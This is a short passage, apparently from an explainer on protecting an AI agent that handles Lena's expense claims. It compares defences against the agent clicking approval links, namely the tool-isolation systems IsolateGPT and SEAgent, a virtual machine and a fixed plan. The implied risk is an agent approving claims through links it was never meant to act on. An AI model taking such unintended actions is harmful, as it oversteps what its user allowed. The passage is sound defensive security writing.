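None of these defences requires the expenses company to change its site, so they are easier to introduce than links that carry their own authority. However, IsolateGPT and SEAgent work with named tools, so they would need extra software to recognise that an agent's click on a link on the screen opens a browser. The virtual machine limits the link's effects whether or not the click is recognised.

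If the agent only has to write the summary, the fixed plan is the least trouble for Lena, because the task doesn't require any links. If she wants the agent to open the claims, she has to sign the virtual machine in to the expenses system, and the approval links will then work in the virtual machine too.
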